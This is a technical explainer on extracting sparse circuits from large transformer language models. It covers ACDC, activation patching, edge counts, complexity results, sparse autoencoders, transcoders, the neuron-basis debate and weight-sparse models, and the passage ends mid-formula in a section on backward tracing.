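# Extracting sparse circuits from billion-parameter language models without searching the whole graph

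## What a circuit is and why the whole graph is too large to search

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text by passing the text through many layers of arithmetic. Training sets the numbers in those layers, called parameters, and no programmer assigns a purpose to any of them. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out how a network's internal computations produce its output. Researchers usually study one narrow behaviour at a time and look for its circuit, which is the small set of internal parts, and the connections between them, that accounts for the behaviour.

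Researchers found early circuits by hand in language models with about a hundred million parameters or fewer, then automated the work by testing every connection in turn. Neither approach works well on a model with billions of parameters, where there are millions of connections and each test requires at least one run of the model. Methods for larger models therefore skip part of the testing, and which part depends on the method.

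### The transformer as a graph

Nearly all these models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. The vector at each token position is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it.

Each layer has two stages. In the first, several attention heads work in parallel, and each can carry information from earlier positions to the current one. A head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at each earlier position. The match between the query and each key determines how much weight that position gets, and the value holds the information the head carries over. In the second stage, a feed-forward network, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector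 into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the logits to probabilities.

Since every output stays in the running sum, a component receives the outputs of all earlier components and not only those of the layer below. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write this as a recurrence. If component i computes the function f_i, its output is

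y_i = f_i(y_0 + y_1 + … + y_(i−1)),

where y_0 is the embedded input. Each term inside the bracket is a separate connection, and this is what makes it natural to draw the model as a computational graph. The components are the nodes. An edge runs from one node to another if, in the definition that *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) uses, the output of the one contributes to the input of the other through the residual stream. Edges only ever point forward, so the graph has no loops. A circuit is then a subgraph, often a very small one: *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) puts typical circuits at under 5% of a model's edges.

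Researchers choose how finely to divide the model. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) uses whole attention heads and MLP layers as nodes. *Wired for Overconfidence* splits each head into its four weight matrices. Others use single neurons or learned features. *Circuit Tracing* obtains such features by replacing the MLPs with a more interpretable component that imitates them.

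### Switching parts off

Two tasks recur in this literature, both first worked out on GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the model unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). They scored the model by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

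Ablation tests whether a given head matters here by switching it off and checking whether the score falls. One can set the head's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the head's average output as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, and instead replaced each activation with its mean over prompts built from the same templates with three unrelated names. This kept the grammar and removed the information about which name occurs twice.

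Activation patching takes the replacement value from one other prompt. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three runs of the model: a clean run on the original prompt, a corrupted run on a version altered to remove the relevant signal, and a run in which one component takes its activation from the other prompt and the model recomputes everything downstream. For IOI, the altered version might swap the two names, so that "John" becomes the right answer. Placing a corrupted activation in the clean run tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, while placing a clean activation in the corrupted run tests whether it is enough to restore the behaviour.

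The same operation works on a single edge. To remove the edge from j to i, the experimenter gives component i the corrupted value of y_j, while every other component that takes input from j still receives the clean value.

Using experiments of this kind, Wang and colleagues worked backward from the logits and identified 26 of the model's 144 heads. Some of these heads detect that a name has occurred before. Others use that signal to steer attention away from the repeated name, and a third group, the "name movers", copies the remaining name to the output. They also found backup heads, which take over the copying only when the regular name movers are disabled. The effect of removing one part therefore depends on which other parts are still there, so scoring parts one at a time can mislead any search for circuits.

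The other task is greater-than. On a prompt like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 small puts most of its probability on two-digit endings above 17. The measure is the probability of valid endings minus that of invalid ones. The corrupted prompts use a start year ending in 01, so almost every ending is valid. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, again started at the output. They found that the MLPs of layers 8 to 11 and one attention head contributed directly to the logits, then traced the inputs to those MLPs back one layer at a time until they reached the heads that pick up the digits of the start year.

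### ACDC: one edge at a time

That backward procedure is regular enough to program, and Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) did so in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers still compare later methods against their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). ACDC takes a graph, a set of clean prompts with their corrupted counterparts, and a threshold τ, and runs as follows.

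1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store every activation. Take the whole graph G as the starting candidate, H.
2. Sort the nodes from output to input and begin at the output.
3. Pick an edge into the current node and remove it provisionally, substituting the stored corrupted activation. Edges removed earlier stay removed.
4. Run the clean prompts through this reduced candidate and compare its predictions with those of the full model. The comparison uses the KL divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions that is zero when they agree.
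5. Drop the edge for good if D_KL(G‖H without the edge) − D_KL(G‖H) < τ. Otherwise put it back.
6. When every edge into the node has had its test, go to the next node back, and stop at the input.

On the greater-than task, one run kept 68 of some 32,000 edges, and all 68 belonged to the circuit that Hanna and colleagues had found by hand. This is the result people usually cite, and it measures precision. The run recovered about a quarter of the hand-found circuit, which came to 262 edges when Conmy and colleagues wrote it out edge by edge. That count is generous because they joined every member of one group of components to every member of the next.

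The results also depend a good deal on the threshold and the measure. Conmy and colleagues swept τ over a range and plotted the share of hand-found edges recovered against the share of other edges wrongly included. The area under this curve is 1 for a perfect method and 0.5 for guessing. On the greater-than task, it was 0.853 when ACDC used the KL divergence and 0.461 when it used the task's own probability difference. The 68-edge circuit came from a run with the probability difference, so it is a good result from a measure that did poorly across thresholds, although their pessimistic way of joining the points lowers the area somewhat. They recommend the KL divergence for general use.

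Some of ACDC's errors follow from its design. It tests each edge once, against the graph as it stands at that moment, so the order of testing can change the outcome. Conmy and colleagues built a toy transformer in which either of two heads can produce the output alone. ACDC removes whichever head it tests first, because the other still produces the output, and then has to keep the second. The resulting circuit includes only one of the real mechanism's two inputs. GPT-2 small also contains heads that lower the score of the correct name in IOI, and ACDC recovered these only at a very low threshold, along with many heads that the manual analysis had not listed. The threshold also limits the damage from each removal but not the total, so thousands of removals that each do slightly less damage than τ could add up to a circuit that performs badly. Checking for this requires measuring the finished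 circuit's performance.

### Counting the edges

ACDC's running time depends on the number of edges, and that number follows from the shape of the model. Suppose a transformer has L layers of H heads, and each head has separate inputs for its query, key and value, as Conmy and colleagues draw it. Number the layers from zero. Before layer l there are 1 + (H+1)l outputs in the residual stream: the embedding, plus H heads and one MLP for each earlier layer. Each head in the layer receives every one of those three times over. The layer's MLP receives them once each, together with the H heads of its own layer. The final output receives everything. Summing over layers gives these totals:

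| Model shape | Edges into heads | Edges into MLPs | Edges into the output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, 12 heads (GPT-2 small) | 31,320 | 1,014 | 157 | 32,491 |
| 32 layers, 32 heads (Llama-7B) | 1,574,400 | 17,424 | 1,057 | 1,592,881 |
| 40 layers, 40 heads (CodeLlama-13B) | 3,842,400 | 33,620 | 1,641 | 3,877,661 |

The last total matches the 3.88 million that Bhaskar and colleagues report for CodeLlama-13B. Conmy and colleagues report 32,923 for GPT-2 small, which is 432 more than the rule gives, or three extra per head. Counting the links inside each head, from query, key and value to its output, would account for the difference.

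Nearly all the edges run into attention heads, and their number grows roughly with the square of the number of components. A larger model has more edges to test, and each test takes more computation. Going from GPT-2 small to Llama-7B multiplies the edges by 49 and the parameters by about 57. If an ACDC run takes an hour on the small model, the same run on the large one would take roughly 2,800 hours on the same hardware, nearly four months, for a single behaviour. An hour is not a pessimistic guess, since Conmy and colleagues finished one IOI run in 8 minutes on an A100 GPU with a coarser graph that did not split the heads' inputs, and some of their larger runs took several hours. Bhaskar and colleagues consider the method unusable on billion-parameter models. That is a little too strong, since Bayat Makou and colleagues later used it to extract 75 circuits from models of 70 million to 1.4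 billion parameters, but it is right about the order of magnitude.

All these figures count a head as one node, regardless of prompt length. Researchers often want to know at which word a head acts, which requires a separate node for each component at every token position. On IOI prompts, which are only a sentence long, *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) counts an average of about 593,000 edges for GPT-2 small and 25.7 million for Llama-3-8B, another model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer.

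The number of edges depends on how the graph is drawn, so counts from two papers are comparable only if both draw it in the same way. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) takes as nodes the successive states of the residual stream at each position, two per layer, and as edges the operations that lead from one state to the next. For 100 tokens and the same 32 layers of 32 heads, it counts 6,302 nodes and 5,022,103 edges. A token can attend to itself and to any earlier token, which makes 5,050 pairs, and each head has an edge for every pair. With 300 more edges for the MLPs and for the parts of the stream that pass through unchanged, a layer has 161,900 edges. Thirty-one layers have that many, and the last has only 3,203 because only the final position matters for the next token. The total is a fifth of the Llama-3-8B figure on a longer input, since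 this graph links each state only to the next stage and not each component to all later ones.

### Why 2ⁿ is the wrong yardstick

If each of n parts can be in or out of the circuit, there are 2ⁿ possible circuits. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, that number has 9,781 digits. Papers sometimes present it as the amount of computation their method avoids. For example, *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) describes a reduction from O(2ⁿ) for exhaustive enumeration to O(n² log n), where n is the number of nodes.

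No practical method enumerates subsets. A graph with n nodes has at most n(n−1)/2 edges, and ACDC, the standard method of 2023, tests each edge once, so it needs at most about n² tests. The n² log n bound of Uddin and colleagues is no improvement on that. The two figures also don't count quite the same thing. ACDC's tests are runs of the model, whereas the bound of Uddin and colleagues adds up decisions about groups, checks on edges and the upkeep of a sorted queue. A fair claim of speed would compare the number of forward and backward passes with the number that ACDC or a faster successor needs on the same model and task.

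The exponential count does bear on whether a fast method can guarantee finding the best circuit. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove that for many versions of the problem it cannot, unless some widely held beliefs in complexity theory are false. They work with multilayer perceptrons and treat each neuron as a unit. One of their central problems is to find a sufficient circuit, meaning a set of at most u neurons, for a given limit u, that by itself reproduces the network's output on a given input. This problem is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem falls into a class that computer scientists believe is even harder. The versions based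 on ablation and on patching are also NP-hard, and keeping the network shallow does not make these problems tractable.

Settling for a nearly smallest circuit does not help much either. Adolfi and colleagues rule out fast algorithms that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest sufficient circuit, and ones that can come within any chosen percentage of its size. They also rule out three kinds of algorithm that may fail with small probability. The percentage result does not by itself exclude a fast algorithm that guarantees a circuit at most, for example, ten times the smallest size.

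Still, ACDC runs in reasonable time and returns something useful. Adolfi and colleagues explain this with a weaker notion, the quasi-minimal circuit, which suffices for the behaviour and contains at least one known neuron whose removal breaks the behaviour. The rest of the circuit may include any number of unnecessary neurons. Such a circuit is easy to find. If we delete neurons one at a time, in any order, the behaviour must fail at some deletion, because the full network produces it and the empty one does not. The network just before that deletion is a sufficient circuit, and the neuron deleted next is its breaking point. ACDC is well suited to finding such circuits, which they think explains both its successes and the superfluous parts of its results.

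These theorems concern the worst case, and a trained network might have some structure that makes its circuits easier to find than those of a network built to be difficult. Adolfi and colleagues allow for this but think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise. The proofs also apply to the neurons inside a transformer's MLPs, but are less informative about graphs whose nodes are whole heads. Most of them require the circuit's output to match the network's exactly, while experimenters accept a circuit that recovers most of the behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues name approximation of the output as an open direction. Approximate methods can therefore work well in practice, but there is no proof that the circuit they return is the smallest or the only one, so each method has to be justified by measurement.

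### What a search can leave out

Every method in use avoids testing all subsets, so this does not distinguish them. The term "partial search" applies to methods that also avoid other work.

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) describes the direct approach, which corrupts each edge separately and records how far performance falls. Gradients can estimate this drop for all edges at once, using two forward passes and one backward pass, so a method doesn't have to intervene on every edge.

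Alternatively, a method can avoid expanding every node by starting at the output and following only the connections that look strong enough, which leaves large regions of the graph unexamined. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, search this way for whole paths from input to output. The number of such paths grows exponentially with the model's depth and width, and they extend a path only if its contribution so far exceeds a threshold. Kervadec and colleagues instead stop when they have collected a fixed number of edges. The risk differs from that of a rough score, because a part that matters only through a weak-looking connection gets no score at all.

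A third way to reduce the search is to accept or reject whole layers, or clusters of related nodes, and look inside only those accepted. Uddin and colleagues propose a search of this type. But if a group looks unimportant as a whole, the method discards everything in it, including any part that the behaviour needs.

A method can combine these savings, but it still needs at least one complete forward pass through the model to obtain activations, and methods that compare two prompts need a pass for each. The resulting circuit also does not run faster than the full model, because testing it by patching requires computing the corrupted activations with the full network and substituting them for everything outside the circuit. Conmy and colleagues note that their techniques generally make forward passes slower. Partial search reduces the number of passes, but the computation each pass requires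 still grows with the size of the model.

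## Choosing the behaviour, the comparison and the units

Before searching for a circuit, a researcher has to choose which prompts represent the behaviour, what to compare them with, how to score the output and which parts of the model to treat as nodes. The same algorithm can return quite different circuits depending on these choices.

### Contrasting prompts

Most methods trace the prediction of one next token, so they suit behaviours that show up in a single word, such as subject-verb agreement. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies agreement in Llama 3.1 8B with four types of sentence, using 300 pairs of prompts per type to find a circuit and 40 more to test it. In the simplest type, the model should continue "The parents" with "are" and the contrasting prompt, "The parent", with "is". The two prompts are otherwise alike, so differences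 in the model's internal state should mostly reflect grammatical number.

The word that changes between the prompts determines which mechanism the search will find. Two of the four types begin with "The athlete that the managers". In one, the model must predict "like", and the contrasting prompt changes "managers" to "manager". In the other, the prompt already includes "like" and the model must predict the main verb, so the contrasting prompt changes "athlete" to "athletes". The model must make that verb agree in number with the first noun, even though the second noun is nearer.

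Many scoring methods multiply the change in a part's activation between the two contrasting prompts, Δv = v(x) − v(x′), by an estimate of how strongly the output depends on that part. A part with the same activation on both prompts scores zero, however much the prediction depends on it. This excludes parts that only detect that a verb should come next.

The greater-than task shows how much the choice of contrast can matter. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, used a method that needs no contrast to count how often each attention head of GPT-2 small contributed to the prediction, then repeated the count on two sets of altered prompts. When the start year ended in 01, the contrast that Hanna and colleagues had used, the same heads remained important, so comparing this count with the original would not single them out. When the start year ended in 00, the greater-than heads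 became less important. Ferrando and Voita explain that after 01 the model still has to rule out 00. This explanation is a little loose, since 00 is not greater than 00 either, but the measured change in the heads' importance does not depend on it.

They conclude that patching is fragile, which goes too far as a criticism of the original circuit. They count only whether a head contributes, while patching is also sensitive to what it contributes. A head that passes on "17" in one prompt and "01" in the other is active in both, and swapping its output can still change the answer. Their result does support the narrower claim that a head's relevance is always relative to the difference between two sets of prompts, and that changing one digit of the contrast can change which heads are relevant.

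The same split appeared on the indirect-object task. Some heads were active on nearly every prompt, including the contrasting prompts with three different names, and heads that attend to the previous token were important on both kinds of prompt. These heads are needed to explain the full prediction, but not to explain what is special about the task.

Some behaviours have no natural contrast. Arora and colleagues therefore also tried scoring each part against zero rather than its value on a second prompt, and still found small circuits for subject-verb agreement. Without the second prompt, however, the search cannot subtract the general-purpose parts.

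### Logit difference and KL divergence

With a right answer y and a wrong answer y′, the usual score is the logit difference,

m(x) = logit_y(x) − logit_y′(x).

For tasks with several right answers, such as greater-than, *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the average logit of the wrong answers from the average logit of the right ones.

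Because the model converts logits to probabilities with a softmax, the logit difference equals ln(p_y / p_y′), so it doesn't measure how much probability goes to other tokens. Suppose the full model gives "are" a probability of 0.6 and "is" 0.1, while a candidate circuit gives them 0.06 and 0.01. Both have a logit difference of ln 6, or about 1.79, even though the circuit puts 93% of its probability on other tokens.

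The KL divergence compares the whole distribution. If P is the full model's distribution over next tokens and Q the circuit's, then

D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ_t P(t) ln (P(t) / Q(t)).

In the example, the KL divergence is about 1.27, provided the other words keep their relative probabilities, so the circuit would fail on this measure. A circuit that omits the GPT-2 small heads that lower the correct name's score can have a larger logit difference than the full model, but the KL divergence counts this improvement as an error because the circuit's predictions differ from the model's. The drawback of the KL divergence is that a circuit must reproduce everything about the prediction, including parts unrelated to the behaviour. The logit difference is better for studying how the model chooses between two answers, and the KL divergence is better when the circuit is meant to replace the model.

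### One prompt or a whole task

Researchers can extract a circuit from one prompt or average each part's effect on the score over many. Averaging removes the effects of incidental wording, but a part that raises the score on half the prompts and lowers it on the other half can average to zero. A circuit extracted from one prompt keeps such parts but may also include some that matter only for that prompt. *Circuit Tracing* uses single prompts, which also lets researchers study a sentence without first writing similar ones.

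A finding from one prompt can be tested on others. Arora and colleagues traced how the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Answering takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They used the sum of the five highest logits instead of a contrast. They then took the highest-scoring neuron among the parts that promoted capitals and scaled its activation up or down on 50 questions of the same kind. On most of them, scaling this one neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

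### Heads, layers and neurons

Attention heads and whole MLP layers are the coarsest units in common use. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads and 32 MLP layers, few enough to examine one by one. *Circuit Tracing* objects that such components play many unrelated roles across different texts. Showing that an MLP layer matters for a task does not explain what the layer does.

The natural way to divide an MLP is into its neurons, the hidden units between its input and output. In recent models, neuron i computes

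h_i = SiLU(g_i · x) × (u_i · x),

where x is the layer's input, g_i and u_i are learned vectors, and SiLU is a smooth function that is close to zero for strongly negative inputs. Its effect on the rest of the model is simple. As Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe it, a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each layer, or 458,752 in all.

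For several years most researchers considered neurons unusable, because many of them respond to inputs with nothing obvious in common. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the best-known of these polysemantic neurons, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

### Superposition and learned features

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction across many neurons. A space of d dimensions can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition*, published in September 2022 on Anthropic's interpretability research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks.

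The price is interference. If concept i has strength a_i and direction u_i (a vector of length 1), then measuring the activation along u_i gives

a_i + Σ_(j≠i) a_j (u_j · u_i).

For random directions, each product u_j · u_i is about 1/√d in size, so k other active concepts of similar strength add noise of about √(k/d) times the signal. With 4,096 dimensions, the noise is about 16% of the signal when 100 other concepts are active, and about as large as the signal when 4,000 are. Superposition therefore works only if few of the concepts are active at a time.

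If models store concepts in this way, the right units are the directions, and researchers have to find them. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation x as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero:

f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre.

g is a nonlinear function that sets most entries to zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the number or strength of the active features. The SAEs that Arora and colleagues tested have eight features per dimension of x.

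An SAE describes the model's state at one place. To see how one feature leads to another, a researcher still has to trace its effect through the MLPs in between, where that effect depends on which other features are active. A transcoder avoids this by learning to predict an MLP's output from its input through a layer of sparse features.

*Circuit Tracing* extends this to a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to their own layer and to all later ones. If x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations are

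a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ),

where JumpReLU leaves values above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. The reconstruction of the layer's MLP output y^ℓ adds up contributions from that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_(ℓ′=1…ℓ) W_dec^(ℓ′→ℓ) a^ℓ′.

Training minimises the sum of two losses,

L_MSE = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖²,

L_sparsity = λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ · a_i^ℓ),

in which λ and c are constants and W_dec,i^ℓ collects all the output vectors of feature i. Since tanh levels off at 1, a very active feature costs little more than a moderately active one, and the penalty comes close to counting active features. The factor ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ is there because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and enlarging the output vectors to match.

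Letting transcoder features write to several layers makes circuits shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merged into features of the first layer. But the per-layer graph also had Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other, and the cross-layer graph lacks this interaction. If the original model works this way, the cross-layer graph misdescribes the mechanism even where it predicts the right output.

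Replacing every MLP with its reconstruction is a demanding test of such features. When a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. The prompts were random passages whose next token the original model predicted correctly, but with less than 80% confidence. They excluded easy tokens, on which agreement would probably have been higher, so the 50% figure does not mean that the features capture half of what the model does.

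That model had an average of 88 active features per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger Anthropic model, had an error of 21.7% with 30 million features, of which 235 were active per token. Attribution graphs represent what the features fail to reconstruct as error nodes, which have no explanation.

### The case for neurons

*Circuit Tracing* compared its features with neurons and found the features much better on its measures of interpretability, sparsity and reconstruction. For that comparison, it set every neuron activation below a fixed threshold to zero. Arora and colleagues object that nobody had run the simplest control, applying the same gradient-based tracing method to unmodified neurons.

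They also point out that earlier circuit studies often used the wrong neuron baseline, the coordinates of the MLP's output vector. Those coordinates have no special status, because the output is a sum of vectors pointing in arbitrary directions. Inside the MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which favours aligning concepts with individual neurons. Switching to the activations inside the MLP made circuits for subject-verb agreement about 100 times smaller. A better attribution method then closed the remaining gap to SAEs.

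The resulting circuits have between one and two hundred neurons. Llama 3.1 8B recovered nearly all of its logit difference when about 200 neurons were kept and every other neuron was held at its mean. It lost nearly all of the difference when only those 200 were held at their means. The attention heads ran as usual throughout, so these neurons are only the MLP part of the mechanism.

On the Dallas question, the search returned 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues hand-picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", that Anthropic's researchers had found in a different model with cross-layer transcoders. Scaling the activations changed the model's top answer for every group but one. The agreement is somewhat less impressive because the neurons were hand-picked, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit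 still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Two groups made broader claims in the autumn of 2026. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, where a pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. He warns that this percentage depends on how weak an activation is included and on what counts as a single job. He thinks much of the apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons that start by detecting one thing and generalise from it. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

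His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) report measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron they studied. Using only the description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

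Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's Fellows programme, examined what neurons output as well as what activates them in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in a seemingly unrelated one asking who wrote one of the Gospels. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This standard is more lenient than the older one, but tracing a single prompt is still unambiguous because only one of the neuron's causes is present. In a circuit averaged over many prompts, the unrelated causes would appear together.

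*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) appeared within weeks as a reply to Goodfire and applied the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needs on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of such neurons rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire's own figure also rises, from 7.8% to about 18% of active neurons kept, when one includes the expert that every token passes through, which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched.

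These numbers are compatible with a circuit of 200 neurons, because one contrast can depend on few neurons even when a whole prediction depends on far too many to read. Keeping the loss low requires preserving everything the model predicts. The agreement experiment measures only one logit difference and leaves the other neurons at their means, so whatever the two prompts have in common cancels out.

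Learned features still cover more concepts than single neurons do. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features have input and output directions that match a single neuron's, and activations that track it. The remaining features vary with the random seed used in training, which is a reason to distrust them as parts of the model. But they represent many interpretable concepts that no single neuron represents, and a neuron circuit would have to express these through groups of neurons.

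The strongest argument for using neurons as units is that they are part of the model itself. They leave no reconstruction error, need no extra training and stay the same across analyses. SAEs can split one concept into several narrower features, or a specific feature can take over some of the cases that a general one should cover.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, proposes that the residual stream compresses many concepts into few dimensions but MLP neurons do not, which would fit much of this evidence. In her view, the residual stream needs compression more, and interference everywhere would add too much noise. In Llama 3.1 8B, the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, while each layer has 14,336 neurons. If she is right, neurons are suitable units for what MLPs compute, while learned directions remain useful for what passes between layers.

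### Sparse factors of the weights

Yan and colleagues take their units from the model's weight matrices instead of its activations. Their method, Sparse Weight Decomposition (SWD), approximates a matrix W by a product AB of two matrices that consist largely of zeros. For an input h, written as a row vector,

hW ≈ hAB = Σ_i (h · A_(:,i)) B_(i,:).

Each term is one unit. Column i of A specifies which input coordinates unit i reads, and row i of B specifies which output coordinates it writes to. Since both have few nonzero entries, each unit has few connections, and a researcher can hold one unit at its mean without altering the other terms. Unlike an SAE, SWD doesn't limit how often a unit is active.

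The method looks for the A and B that minimise

E‖hW − hAB‖²  subject to  ‖A‖₀ + ‖B‖₀ ≤ K,

where the average E runs over activations from sample text, ‖·‖₀ counts nonzero entries and K is the budget of nonzero weights. Finding the best solution is NP-hard. SWD therefore uses a heuristic that adjusts A with B fixed, then B with A fixed, and repeatedly sets the smallest entries to zero to stay within the budget. A variant needs no text at all and simply makes AB close to W. At high sparsity it reproduces the weights better and the model's behaviour worse, because it spends part of its budget on inputs that the model rarely sees.

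Most of the tests replaced a single matrix. For one MLP output matrix in GPT-2 small, SWD reached a low error after a few thousand tokens of text, while the trained alternatives needed about a million. Yan and colleagues then extracted circuits for four tasks, including greater-than and indirect objects, comparing only replacements whose losses differed by at most 0.001. SWD needed fewer edges than transcoders both to preserve the behaviour and to destroy it. They count each nonzero weight in a unit's read or write vector as an edge. This count favours SWD because a transcoder feature normally connects to every coordinate, but they report that SWD also needed fewer units.

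The pattern held on Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and on Qwen3.5-27B. In the 27B model, too, only one MLP matrix was factored, and the rest of the model ran unchanged. The test shows that the factorisation works on a matrix from a model of that size, but a circuit within one matrix falls far short of a circuit for the behaviour.

Yan and colleagues replaced a full set of matrices only in GPT-2 small, where they factored all 48 attention and MLP matrices and kept 26.77 million nonzero weights. The errors accumulated, and the model's loss on new text was 3.90. Tuning the nonzero values without adding connections lowered the loss to 3.44. A model they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45. SWD used 20.6 million tokens for factoring and tuning together, about 0.7% of the 2.88 billion used to train the model from scratch.

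That percentage leaves out the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2, so it is a fair measure of the training required only if a trained model is already available. The tuning also rewarded predicting text correctly rather than matching the original GPT-2, so the tuned model's computation may differ from the one it was supposed to expose.

### Models trained sparse from the start

The model trained from scratch in that comparison follows the method in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). The OpenAI team trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. In their circuits, a node is a single neuron or channel, and an edge is a single nonzero weight.

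On 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with the same training loss. One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string. An early MLP detects the opening mark and its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. Another circuit averages over all the preceding tokens to measure how deeply lists are nested. Gao and colleagues inferred that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. It did, and it also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability.

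An explanation this complete is hard to obtain from any of the other units. It is possible here because the model has so few connections to account for. But the model was built for the purpose, and such models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of equal ability. Nobody has yet kept them interpretable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights. SWD avoids the extra computation by starting from an existing model, but its units are harder to interpret. Yan and colleagues caution that the units interact and do not always have a single meaning.

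Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps, called bridges, that translate each model's activations into the other's at every layer. When they changed the quotation-mark channel in the sparse model and translated the change across, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second edit, concerning whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Training a sparse counterpart for everything a large model does would take too much compute, so they suggest training one on a narrow and important range of text, such as cases of deception or refusal.

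## Tracing backward from the output under a threshold or a budget

The most direct way to search only part of a computational graph is to start at the output and follow the strongest connections backward. At each step, the search scores only the edges that enter a node it has already reached, keeps some of them, and moves on to the nodes they come from. It computes the scores from the vectors of a single ordinary run, so unlike ACDC, it needs no patching or contrasting prompt.

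### Keeping every edge above a threshold

Ferrando and Voita introduced this approach in 2024 under the name Information Flow Routes. The nodes in their graph are successive states of the residual stream, as in the graph of Kervadec and colleagues. Every state is a sum of vectors, and each vector is an edge. After an MLP, the sum has two terms, the previous state and the MLP's output. After an attention stage, the state at position p is

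x_p + Σ_h Σ_(j≤p) α^h_(p,j) f^h(x_j),

where α^h_(p,j) is the weight that head h gives to position j, and f^h is the linear map that turns the state at j into the vector the head carries over.

They measure how much a term matters by how close it comes to the whole sum. If y = z_1 + … + z_m, then

proximity(z_j, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z_j − y‖₁, 0),

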